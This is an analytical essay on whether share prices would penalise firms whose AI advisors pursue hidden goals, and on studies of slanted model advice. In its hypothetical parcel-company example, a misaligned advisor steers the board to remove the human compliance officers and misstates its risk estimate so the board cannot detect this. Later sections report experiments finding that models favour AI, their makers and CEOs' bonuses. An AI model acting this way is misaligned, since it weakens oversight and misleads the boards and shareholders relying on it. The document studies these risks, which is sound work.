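The advisor's own gain is less obvious, because the computing capacity belongs to the company. Bostrom notes that the value of resources depends on what one can do with them, and that agents that cannot easily use extra resources may not find them worth acquiring. The capacity would help an advisor if the company used it to run more copies of the advisor, or let AI systems decide what to run. The company's payments could also help the advisor's developer train later models. Otherwise, a cloud contract would not help the advisor. Compute is therefore a less convincing target than dependence for an advisor that only answers questions, unless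 its goal is to increase its vendor's sales.

A loyal advisor would suggest committing only to the amount the company is almost certain to use and paying the higher price for the rest. It would also seek the right to resell unused capacity, keep the software compatible with a second supplier, and have someone outside the project report actual use to the board.

### Weakening oversight

Cutting internal checks saves money and speeds up decisions. The salaries of the people who review contracts appear in the accounts every month, but the losses they prevent do not, so cutting review can look like pure savings for years. A misaligned advisor would gain because fewer people could notice its influence or reverse its recommendations. Shareholders lose once the expected cost of missed mistakes exceeds the savings, but they may not discover this until a large mistake occurs. A loyal advisor would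 propose cutting duplicate checks but still having a random sample reviewed by people who do not report to the manager under review.

The board is also a form of oversight, and shareholders can have good reasons to weaken it even if nobody advises them to. Ferreira and Li show this in a model where shareholders choose the chief executive's pay and how independent the board is. Independence here is the chance that the board is "tough", meaning willing to dismiss the chief executive when a better replacement is available.

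The chief executive looks for an opportunity, such as a deal, and finds out whether she can assess it herself. If she can't, the board can help. But asking for help reveals that she couldn't assess it herself, and a tough board will then replace her. She asks only if the bonus she expects from a successful deal outweighs the risk of losing her job. Shareholders want her to ask, so even without AI they may choose a board that is somewhat friendly to her.

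AI gives her a private alternative. It solves fewer of these problems than the board does, but consulting it reveals nothing. If her pay and the board stayed the same, she might stop sharing her difficulties. Write *b* for the board's chance of solving a problem that has defeated her, *k* for the AI's chance, *w* for her bonus, *J* for the value she places on keeping her job, and *q* for the chance that the board is tough. She asks the board if

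*bw + (1 − q)J ≥ kw + J*, or equivalently *q ≤ (b − k)w / J*.

As the AI improves, *k* rises and she stops asking the board at a lower level of independence. Shareholders can respond with a larger bonus or a less independent board. The table applies the formulas to the numbers from Ferreira and Li's charts, in which the board solves 60% of the problems she can't solve and the AI solves 20%. A successful deal is worth 1, and profit covers two periods.

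| Situation | Chance that the board is tough | First bonus | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 0.040 | 1.565 |
| AI, with a less independent board | 28% | 0.033 | 1.563 |
| AI, with the old level of independence and a larger bonus | 50% | 0.060 | 1.549 |

In the model, once the chief executive has access to AI, shareholders do best by choosing the less independent board. This avoids most of the loss they would suffer by insisting on the old level of independence. But they are still slightly worse off than they were without AI, because weak chief executives keep their jobs more often. The AI's problem-solving ability therefore lowers the firm's value, and the firm cannot prevent its chief executive from using the AI. The chief executive does not gain either, since lower pay exactly offsets her greater job security.

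After shareholders adjust, the chief executive takes her hard problems to the board and not to the AI. The loss still arises because just having the option to ask the AI changes what shareholders must offer her.

AI can also make the chief executive better at her own work. She then needs a smaller bonus to look for deals, but a smaller bonus also gives her less reason to ask for help, so shareholders again choose a less independent board. This ability raises the firm's value, so AI's overall effect on value could go either way in the model. Both abilities reduce the board's independence.

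Ferreira and Li then let the board use AI too. If AI improves the board's advice, the chief executive gains more by asking for it, so shareholders can choose a more independent board. This only partly offsets the original fall in independence unless AI helps boards much more than chief executives. If the board's chance of solving a hard problem and the AI's own chance rise by the same amount, independence still falls. AI that lets the board discover the chief executive's difficulties for itself makes no difference, because shareholders have already given her enough reason to reveal them.

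The AI in the model gets some answers right but has no aims, so it can't be misaligned. The board judges the chief executive's ability, not whose goals her strategy serves. The model's predictions are also theoretical and still need testing on real companies. If they are right, a misaligned advisor could face a more lenient board without having done anything to cause this. Investors applying a profit test would have no reason to object, because the added leniency was the most profitable response available.

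### One proposal from two advisors

Suppose the parcel company's chief executive asks the AI advisor to find savings, and it drafts this proposal for the board:

> Replace the 40-person compliance team, which checks customs forms, drivers' hours and dangerous goods, with an AI service. The team costs 4 million euros a year, while the service costs 1.6 million on a five-year contract or 2 million on an annual one. On the longer contract, after 2 million in severance pay, the company saves 10 million over five years. Checks that now take two days will take minutes.

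Every figure is accurate. The plan also deepens AI dependence, spends money on compute and removes the people who could stop a shipment.

The proposal omits an alternative. The company could take the annual contract and keep eight compliance officers, who would review a sample of the AI's decisions and report directly to the board. They would cost 0.8 million a year, and severance for the other 32 would cost 1.6 million. The company would save 4.4 million over five years, 5.6 million less than under the proposal.

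Whether that is money well spent depends mainly on how many mistakes the officers would catch. If the main danger is a 40 million fine, the officers are worth keeping only when they reduce the chance of a fine over the five years by more than 14 percentage points. The shorter contract has some value of its own, which would lower this threshold.

A loyal advisor might estimate the reduction at 5 points and recommend dismissing the whole team. A disloyal one might estimate it at 25 points but write the same proposal because the officers could interfere with the advisor. The board cannot tell from the proposal which estimate the advisor made. If the board asks about keeping some officers, the disloyal advisor can also answer "5 points", and large fines are too rare for the company's records to prove it wrong.

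Adding safeguards to the document would not settle the matter either, since both advisors could include them. For example, if rebuilding the team would take a year, the company could not use a right to cancel at 90 days' notice without breaking the law or stopping deliveries. A loyal advisor would point this out, and so might a careful lawyer.

The board can still protect the company without knowing whether its advisor is loyal. Eight officers and an annual contract would help against a disloyal advisor, a software error or a supplier that raises its prices. This protection costs about 1.1 million a year. A rival without it will report higher profits until something goes wrong, and investors may mistake the difference for better management.

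## Do share prices penalise firms for harming outsiders or serving other masters?

Some of the mistakes that the parcel company's compliance officers catch would hurt people who do not buy from, sell to, work for or invest in the company, such as the neighbours of a depot where a drum of solvent leaks. This is called third-party harm. Economists have measured how far share prices fall when such harm comes to light, and when a firm is found to have cheated its own customers or investors.

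Harming outsiders is different from serving a master other than shareholders. A firm can pollute a river purely to raise its shareholders' profits, and a chief executive can favour a friend's business without hurting any outsider. Evidence on divided loyalty comes mainly from the prices that buyers pay for control of a company and from the value of firms whose shareholders have few rights. A strategy that serves the AI could harm outsiders, cost shareholders money, do both or do neither, so evidence on both outside harm and divided loyalty is relevant.

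### How to measure a lost reputation

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to misconduct, and an event study tries to remove those other movements. The researcher first takes an earlier period, often about a year of trading, and estimates how the firm's shares usually move with the market as a whole. The abnormal return is the part of the movement on the day of the news that this relationship does not predict:

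*abnormal return = R − (α + βM)*

R is the return on the firm's shares that day, M is the return on the whole market, and α and β are the estimates from the earlier period.

Suppose a regulator announces that the parcel company, worth 1,000 million euros, has overcharged its customers. For its shares, α is zero and β is 1.2. The market falls by 1% that day, so the shares should fall by 1.2%. They fall by 5.2%, an abnormal return of −4%, or a loss of 40 million euros. A fine of 5 million and refunds of 10 million explain 15 million of this loss. Researchers call the other 25 million a reputational loss, and interpret it as the cost of customers leaving, lenders charging more and suppliers offering worse terms.

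The figure is a remainder, so it also includes the effect of anything else investors learned that day. Part of the 25 million might be profit the company can no longer make by overcharging. An event study measures only what investors believe within a few days of an announcement. If they misjudge a harm or never hear of it, the share price won't reliably reflect how serious it was.

### Customers, investors and everyone else

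British financial regulation used to suit this method unusually well. Between 2001 and January 2011, Britain's regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, and private lawsuits rarely followed. Investors therefore learned of the wrongdoing and its legal cost on the same day. In American cases, announcements are often spread over several years, from the first inquiry to the last shareholder lawsuit.

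Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with all 341 announcements from that period. They excluded individuals and unlisted companies, which left 83. They then dropped 28 cases in which the news had come out early, and 15 in which the compensation was unspecified, the firm had changed hands or other news could have moved the price.

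In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the firm harmed its customers or investors, typically by selling unsuitable financial products or telling the stock market important news too late. The other 14 involved weak checks against money laundering, trading that distorted another company's share price, and failures to report transactions properly.

| Average, as % of the firm's market value | Customers or investors as victims (26 cases) | Third parties as victims (14 cases) | All 40 cases |
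|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 | −1.68 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Change in value beyond these payments | −2.31 | +0.43 | −1.41 |

Firms that wronged customers or investors lost about 7.5 times as much in reputation as they had to pay. Firms that wronged third parties suffered no measurable reputational loss, even though their fines were larger relative to their value. The paper's better-known figure, "nearly nine times", is the ratio of reputational loss to fines alone across all 40 cases.

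Lost profits from the forbidden activity do not seem to explain the penalty for wronging customers or investors. Armour and colleagues compared wrongs that had clearly been profitable, such as mis-selling, with others that had not, such as failing to protect customers' confidential information, and found about the same reputational losses for both.

The third-party result is less certain. With only 14 cases, the estimate is compatible with a true average loss of 1.5%. Seven of the 14 were reporting failures, which have no obvious victim, so they are a poor guide to how investors would treat a firm that had done grave harm. The difference between the two groups is more reliable, because it passed the paper's statistical tests and the average reaction in third-party cases stayed close to zero when the researchers put back cases they had dropped.

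### Pollution

Environmental violations are a better test because their victims are easier to identify. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream suffer, but they can't punish the company by buying less because they buy nothing from it. Its customers have no direct reason to buy less if the dumping doesn't affect the quality of what they buy.

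The same paper sets out the opposite case. Customers may boycott a polluter, communities may resist its next plant, and buyers may wonder what else a firm falsifies if it falsifies its discharge records. These reactions would reduce the firm's profits, and investors applying a profit test would notice.

In 283 cases from 1980 to 1991, an allegation of an environmental violation lowered the firm's share price by an average of 1.58%, and a formal charge or lawsuit lowered it by 1.92%. On average, the loss in market value was no larger than the legal penalty. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) reached the same conclusion in a later version of the study, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. They also found that the loss was related to the size of the legal penalty, as one would expect if investors were estimating what the firm would have to pay.

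According to the asset manager Mirova's summary, the 2005 paper covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, of which 148 had data on penalties. For those 148, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, against an average loss in share value of 0.62%. The paper describes the legal costs and share losses as having "similar magnitudes", which fits these two averages only loosely. Investors may have expected some of the costs before the first press report, or underestimated them. Either way, no loss was left over to attribute to reputation.

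Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, replicated the original result, then applied the method to newer data. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational penalty was still statistically indistinguishable from zero, even as investors came to care more about the environment. Brady (2018), in *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, suggests that investors who pay more attention to firms' environmental records are less surprised by a new violation. But Brady and colleagues also found that legal penalties had shrunk relative to firms' market values, which could explain the smaller falls even if investors' attention hadn't changed.

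Some later research conflicts with this, finding that share prices fall after surges of online criticism of large firms' environmental, social and governance conduct, even when no particular news prompted the criticism. But criticism of governance is often about harm to shareholders, so this evidence doesn't separate the effect of harming outsiders. The studies of environmental violations are more direct, and they suggest investors respond to what the law makes the firm pay. If a court would fine a company for a strategy that served an AI, the company's shares would fall when investors learned of the case, but the court, not investors, would have set the penalty.

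### Deceiving investors

Share prices fall much further when the firm has lied to the people who fund it. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 American enforcement actions for false accounts that began between 1978 and 2002. Firms lost an average of 38% of their market value as the news came out. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per firm, and in most cases the firm itself paid no fine or settlement.

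Some of that loss is a correction. If false accounts have made a firm look more valuable than it is, its shares will fall when investors see the true figures, even if nobody thinks worse of the managers. In the study, this correction accounts for about 24.5% of the loss, expected legal penalties for 8.8%, and lost reputation for the remaining 66.6%. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in expected legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

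These numbers cover only firms that the authorities caught. They also depend on adding up the price falls from a series of announcements, a method Armour and colleagues criticise because leaks and unrelated news can distort the total. They cite a large study of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith that found smaller reputational losses than earlier work had, and suggest this is because the study included many less serious cases. The multiple of 7.5 should therefore not be applied to every lawsuit, but deceiving investors still costs a firm's shareholders far more than the fines alone.

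An AI advisor that led a company to falsify its accounts or mistreat customers would thus expose it to a severe market penalty, but only once the facts came out. In the British cases, investors typically reacted after a regulator had investigated. A five-year cloud contract involves no wrongdoing for a regulator to announce, and investors may see only a discount.

### What buyers pay for control

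Private benefits of control are the nearest equivalent in finance to an AI advisor's private goals, and they provide the best evidence that investors care who is in charge.

*Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) uses sales of controlling stakes to measure what controlling owners gain for themselves. Each share in a controlling stake earns the same portion of the firm's profits as an ordinary share, but the stake also gives its owner the chance to use the company for their own ends, so buyers should be willing to pay extra for it.

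In January 1999, for example, the Ofer brothers' investment company bought 53% of Israel Corporation for 508 shekels a share. After the announcement, the ordinary shares traded at 363 shekels. The buyers had paid a premium of 40% on 53% of the shares, so the estimated value of control was:

*0.53 × (508 − 363) / 363 = 21% of the value of the firm's equity.*

Dyck and Zingales collected 412 such deals made in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. Control was worth 14% of a firm's equity on average, with each country weighted equally. The country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. (Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* gives the same average and range for a version with 393 deals.) The value can be negative because control can be a burden. In most of the Japanese deals, the buyer was putting new money into a company in financial distress. The estimate for the United States was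 1.8%, or 3.5% after adjusting for sellers' bargaining power.

The market price in this calculation already reflects the new owner, because it is what other investors will pay once they know who has control and have estimated how much of the profit will reach them. On average, the ordinary shares were worth 6% more under the buyer than under the seller. So investors revise a company's share price when they can see that control has changed.

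Share prices can penalise a firm for serving another master even if nobody is caught. Dyck and Zingales argue that a controlling owner can take only what the other shareholders cannot prove in court, because they could stop anything they could prove. One way to take it is through dealings with related firms. Suppose the parcel company's main owner also owns a van dealership, and the company buys its vans there for slightly more than they are worth. Experts could disagree about the fair price, so the other shareholders might never win a case over it, even though the extra would add up across a large fleet. Investors who know about the dealership can protect themselves by paying less for the company's shares.

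This is a serious challenge to the argument about AI advisors. If investors had reason to think that the advisor steered its clients at all, they could mark down every client's shares by the average cost, without having to prove that it steered the parcel company towards plan B.

Similar evidence comes from companies that issue two classes of share with similar dividends but different numbers of votes. If control brought no private benefits, the extra votes would be worth little to a buyer seeking control. In the United States, voting shares normally trade at only a small premium, but it rises sharply when rivals are fighting for control. Estimates from this method can differ widely from those based on controlling stakes. The economist Nenova put the value of control at 23% of equity in both Australia and Brazil, where Dyck and Zingales found 2% and 65% respectively. Dyck and Zingales report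 that the two sets of estimates are otherwise very similar.

Outside investors also seem to hold back where controlling owners take more for themselves. Dyck and Zingales found that in countries where these private benefits were one standard deviation larger, the value of shares held by outsiders was 48% lower relative to national income. This is a correlation across 39 countries, and countries where controlling owners take more tend to have other problems too.

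However, a control premium measures what control is worth to the buyer, which may differ from what it costs everyone else. Dyck and Zingales give the example of an executive who learns of an investment opportunity in a different line of business. If the company cannot or does not want to pursue it, she can do so herself at little or no loss to shareholders. In the parcel company model, a buyer pays for V, the firm's value to whoever steers it, while the other shareholders mark the firm down only for lost profit, P. Control premiums therefore show that investors and buyers take private ends seriously, but not that ordinary investors penalise private ends that cost them nothing.

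Dyck and Zingales also found that private benefits tended to be smaller where shareholders had more legal protection, competition was stronger, newspapers were more widely read and tax compliance was better. A tax authority claims a share of a company's profit, so like an outside shareholder it has reason to check where the profit went. It would have reason to question the overpriced vans, but not plan B, under which the parcel company reports every euro it earns.

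### How long investors took to price weak shareholder rights

Rules that protect managers from shareholders are another sign that those in control may have goals of their own. These rules include staggered elections for directors, which prevent shareholders from replacing the whole board at once, and limits on shareholders' power to call meetings. Many American companies adopted such rules during the takeover battles of the 1980s.

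Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, tracked 24 provisions of this kind at about 1,500 large American firms. Their index, often called the G-Index, adds one point for each rule that weakens shareholders' rights. They called firms scoring 5 or less "democracies" and those scoring 14 or more "dictatorships". An investor who bought the democracies and bet against the dictatorships from September 1990 to December 1999 would have earned an abnormal return of 8.5% a year.

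The nine-year gap in returns is evidence that the market was late to penalise disloyal management. Had investors in 1990 fully understood what weak shareholder rights would cost them, shares in these firms would already have been cheap and would then have earned ordinary returns. The persistence of the gap suggests that the firms kept disappointing investors who had paid too much for their shares.

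Later data fit this interpretation. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, applied the same method to 2000–2008 and found that the abnormal returns had vanished. They argue that investors had learned to tell well-governed firms from badly governed ones. Press coverage of corporate governance jumped at the start of the 2000s, as did the number of shareholder resolutions from large institutions. Until the end of 2001, earnings announcements from well-governed firms tended to surprise investors and professional analysts more favourably than those from badly governed firms, but the difference disappeared after that.

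Firms with weak shareholder rights still had lower valuations after the returns had disappeared. Gompers and colleagues had found that by 1999 each additional point on the index was associated with an 11.4 percentage point lower Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the replacement cost of its assets. Bebchuk and colleagues found that the link with Q and with operating performance remained strong in the 2000s. Once investors have learned to account for weak rights, the shares should stay cheap, but trading on those rights should no longer bring easy profits.

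Two problems weaken this evidence. First, firms were not assigned their rules at random, so Gompers and colleagues make no strong claim that the rules caused the poor results, and they found that other observable characteristics could explain up to a third of the difference in performance. Second, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, checked the G-Index against the original company charters and found an error rate above 80%. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the link between good governance and higher returns. Bebchuk and colleagues relied on the same index, so their account of investors' learning also needs checking against the corrected data.

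If their account is broadly right, it is only partly reassuring. Investors took more than a decade to learn to price managers' freedom to please themselves, even though the rules were in public documents and specialists published lists of them.

### Could investors price the choice of AI advisor?

These studies support the claim that markets price disloyalty when it predicts losses to investors and investors can see who is in control. An AI advisor's disloyalty might predict such losses, but at present investors can rarely see who is in control.

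Investors learn about a new controlling owner from an announcement, but an executive can consult an AI advisor without telling anyone. Most of the public-company staff in Deloitte's survey could not say whether their own board had used AI for strategy, and outside investors will generally know less. Companies could disclose which advisor they use, but that would be of limited help unless they also reported which decisions it influenced and how often executives followed its advice.

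Even if companies disclosed all this, investors would still need to know how much the advice costs them. They could try to estimate this by comparing the clients of different advisors. In the parcel company example, the loyal advisor's plan earns 2 million a year more on average than the misaligned advisor's, and each plan's yearly results have a standard deviation of 10 million. If each advisor had many clients like this company, with independent results, investors would need about 200 company-years of results per advisor for the gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. That is feasible for a popular product. If the gap were only 0.2 million, they would need about 20,000 company-years per advisor.

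Real companies differ in many more ways, and better firms may choose better advisors, so the true requirement would be higher. The advisor would also have to stay the same while the evidence accumulated. The governance rules that Gompers and colleagues studied hardly changed in a decade, but AI developers replace their models far more often. Investors might not learn that a model had been costing its clients 2% a year until those clients had moved to its successor.

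Investors may have learned about weak shareholder rights from disappointing results, but they would learn little that way here. Plan B raises the parcel company's profit, so its results would pleasantly surprise analysts. The company's shares ought to rise on the news that it had hired the advisor, even if investors knew about the advisor's private goal. They would mark the company down only in comparison with one that had an equally able but loyal advisor.

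Even that comparison disappears if nearly every company uses the same advisor. An event study would have trouble too, because news of a fault in the advisor would push down the whole market, and the method subtracts market-wide movements before measuring the effect of the news.

Investors might get a hint of a vendor's motives from its prices. Dyck and Zingales inferred the value of control from what buyers would pay for it. Similarly, a vendor that sells strategic advice for much less than it costs to provide may be paying for influence. But technology companies often sell at a loss to attract customers, so a low price would be weak evidence. It also wouldn't help investors detect a goal that arose by accident in training, because the vendor would not know there was any influence to pay for.

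Better information could therefore help investors spot a plan that earns less than the alternatives. It would not help if the AI-serving plan were the most profitable one, or nearly so, because investors who cared only about returns would have no reason to mark the shares down. The choice of plan would matter to the planners who lost their jobs, and perhaps to people outside the company if dependence on AI later did harm, but these people do not set the share price.

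## Do today's AI advisors favour AI, or anyone else, in their advice?

Investors who look only at profits might need hundreds of company-years of results to notice that an advisor slants its advice. Researchers can test for a slant more directly by asking a model the same question many times, varying one detail that shouldn't affect the answer, and measuring how much the answer changes. Such tests have found several slants, some favouring AI and some favouring other parties, including the chief executive.

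### How highly models rate AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked lists of five recommendations on investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups. The prompts didn't mention AI, yet it appeared in about 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about study or start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments, the topic closest to company strategy.

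Trabelsi and colleagues call this result "prominence" rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. AI may have been one of the five best things to study in 2026. The prompts also asked for the "top", "best" or most promising options at the moment, and the researchers cite other work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

To test for bias, the researchers compared the models' pay estimates with American records of the prevailing wage, the usual pay for an occupation in an area, which employers report when they sponsor foreign workers. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 others in the same occupation, industry, state, year and wage level. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was in the same direction for all 11 models.

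In a follow-up with 495 pairs of jobs, the researchers swapped the titles within each pair and changed nothing else. Giving a job the AI title raised the pay estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. The 2.7% may be too low, because it is based on prevailing wages, which describe an occupation and can miss what a particular employer pays for AI skills. The swap also replaced the whole title, so other words in it could explain part of the rise.

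The bias seems to be specific to AI rather than part of a general enthusiasm for technology. The models also estimated how many degrees and other qualifications American college programmes had awarded. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were about 28% higher for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from enthusiastic writing about AI in the models' training text, and that instructions telling a model it is an AI assistant may add to it.

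A bias of this size could decide between two plans with similar profits. In the parcel company example, plan A earns 100 million euros with human planners and plan B earns 98 million with an AI planner. An advisor that overestimated plan B's profit by 2.1% would recommend it even if the advisor had no goal of its own. But the researchers did not test profit forecasts, and the salary error could work against AI, because it would make AI engineers look more expensive to hire.

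### People or algorithms?

The choice between plans A and B is partly a choice between people and software. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested such choices on eight models in 2024. When asked directly, every model rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. The researchers then showed each model ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked it to bet on one of them. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so a good judge would have bet on the algorithm half the time. In a task about students' results, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time.

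The researchers repeated both tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. These were much better at picking the stronger predictor, and their remaining preference for algorithms was of borderline statistical significance. When asked for ratings, however, they rated the algorithm above the human more often than the older models had. An executive may therefore get a fair comparison from a current model by showing it the planners' track record, but may not by only asking whether to trust people or software.

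### AI-written text and the maker's own interests

Models also tend to prefer text written by models. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gave models pairs of advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 advertisement 88% of the time. Human research assistants preferred the GPT-4 version in only 28% of comparisons, so its quality doesn't obviously explain the models' choice. The humans also leaned towards GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers, so the models may have preferred those because they were better written.

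*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models preferred résumés they had written themselves to human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. A company could have the same problem when its advisor compares a software vendor's AI-written pitch with a memo written by its human planners.

Whether a model favours its own text over another model's is less clear. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a later version of the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which the same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them. A model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general tastes and the text's general appeal would predict, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a five-point difference. Żatuchin, who has a business interest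 in the subject, concludes that the models share a taste for AI-written text. This is a shared lean, a bias in the same direction in AI advisors from different makers, and it affects whether a second advisor would help.

Some models favour the company that made them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had users ask how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and varied which AI company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models were neutral about OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

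The same researchers also found a bias in what a model mentioned. A user with an interesting job was offered a better-paid but duller one, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A reader who checked the paper would have found it real and relevant. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer, but most of the other models almost never did.

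These effects were mostly small. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than its rivals. Some of the bias was easy to remove. When coding agents graded answers labelled with different models' names, they favoured some names over others, even though one model had written all the answers. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers eliminated the effect. A company choosing between software suppliers could also remove their names before asking an AI to compare the bids, as long as nothing else in the bids identified them.

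### When the AI reports to the chief executive

An advisor can also favour the person it works for over the company. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested this with an invented company whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The AI had to recommend how much to spend on a project, such as a $75,000 research programme that might bring in revenue three years later. Spending less would raise this year's income.

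The researchers kept the facts about each project the same and varied two other things. Projected income either cleared the bonus target by $40,000 or missed it by $30,000, and two sentences in the instructions made the AI accountable to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version told the AI to be objective and to consider long-term value. Across 5,757 trials with eight models, the AI recommended deeper cuts when the bonus was at risk:

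| The AI reports to | Extra cut when the bonus is at risk, in percentage points of the budget | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 | below 0.001 |
| Board | 3.5 | 0.021 |
| Outside auditor | 4.3 | 0.010 |

An advisor might have legitimate reasons to cut spending when income is falling short, so the best measure of loyalty is how much stronger this response is under the chief executive than under others. It is 3.8 points stronger than under the auditor (p = 0.065) and 4.2 points stronger than under the board and auditor together (p = 0.027). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The 0.065 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. The evidence is therefore only suggestive.

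A follow-up gives stronger support. The AI always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus belonged either to the chief executive or to another executive of similar rank. Putting the chief executive's bonus at risk increased the recommended cut by 12.2 points, compared with 4.2 points for the other executive's bonus. The 8.0-point gap has a one-sided p-value of 0.008, although the follow-up tested only four models. The models also did not respond to the bonus when the project was an equipment purchase, which would not have affected operating income.

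Five of the eight models in the main experiment showed a significant increase in cuts when they reported to the chief executive and the bonus was at risk. The other three, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not. After pilot tests, So and Imas had chosen the eight to include both more and less responsive models, so five in eight is not an estimate of how common the bias is. The models were mostly small or old, and none was among the strongest of 2026.

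The bias favoured the boss, not the AI. It still matters for market discipline because the recommended cut would help the company hit its income target. Investors would see a good result this year and might never hear about the project the company had given up. Shareholders have always had to worry about this kind of private benefit, but now an apparently objective analysis supports it.

In the four models that the researchers could still test, adding one sentence saying that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation reduced the extra cut from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general request to disclose conflicts reduced it by only about a quarter, too little to distinguish from chance. The specific instruction works only if whoever writes it knows what the conflict is, and a board that can look up its chief executive's bonus has no comparable record of an AI advisor's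 goals.

### Priorities that the vendor built in

Developers train a model to follow certain values before they sell access to it, and the client cannot retrain it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested how far a client can still change the model's recommendations. In one of 20 scenarios, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Park first asked the model for a recommendation without pressure, then added a short appeal to shareholders' returns, a financial crisis or threats from competitors.

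The test measures how often this pressure reversed an initial preference for the more cautious or ethical option. A small Llama model reversed its preference in 67% of cases before its maker trained it to follow values and instructions, and in 8.8% afterwards. Among commercial models, GPT-5 mini reversed in 25% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7%.

Park also calculates how far a prompt must shift a model to reverse its preference. If *p* is the share of answers that favour the cautious option without pressure, the required shift is

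*−½ ln(4p(1 − p))*.

This is zero when the model is evenly split, about 0.5 when *p* is 90%, and about 1.6 when *p* is 99%. The measure assumes that training limits how far any prompt can move the model. Nobody outside the developer can observe that limit directly, but pressure reversed the trained Llama model's initial preference less often when that preference was stronger, roughly as the formula predicts.

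Training also changed whose interests came first. When Park asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups with competing requests, shareholders came first 69% of the time before training and 28% after, while customers rose from 8% to 42%. A company that bought the trained model would, without asking for it, get an advisor that puts customers first more often than shareholders. Its owners might be happy with that, but they would need to run a test like this one to know about it.

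Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve this problem, but the experiments support a weaker claim. The prompts were deliberately simple, and a detailed statement of the company's priorities might work better than a sentence about a crisis. The ranking test also covered only one pair of small models.

An AI model's built-in values can protect people when the market doesn't. Under pressure, both commercial models kept their preferences in every scenario about physical safety or honesty. But in scenarios about third parties' welfare, pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's preference in seven of nine cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in one of nine. So at least one vendor's model was easiest to sway in an area where share prices also seem to do little to discipline companies.

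### How far do people follow AI advice?

A slanted recommendation matters only if it changes what someone does. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on how the investments performed. Each person then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, aggressive or conservative, and could revise their own.

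About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in people's final portfolios. Most people (81%) made some change. Of those, 95% moved towards the advice, and on average they made about half the change it suggested. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

If executives responded in the same way, and an advisor recommended a cloud contract 4 million euros larger than a loyal advisor would, the final contract would be larger by about 37% of that difference, or 1.5 million euros, on average. But the experiment does not show how advice affects all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to replace a chief executive or buy a competitor. The participants also saw all 11 products before they heard from the AI, so an advisor that draws up the list of options may have more influence. Its influence may be smaller if a board debates the proposal for weeks.

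The pension experiment also resembles a near-tie. People who received the aggressive advice took more risk and could expect higher returns, but their Sharpe ratios, a standard measure of return relative to risk, did not detectably differ from those of people who didn't receive it. Someone who judged the portfolios only by that ratio would not have noticed the advice's effect.

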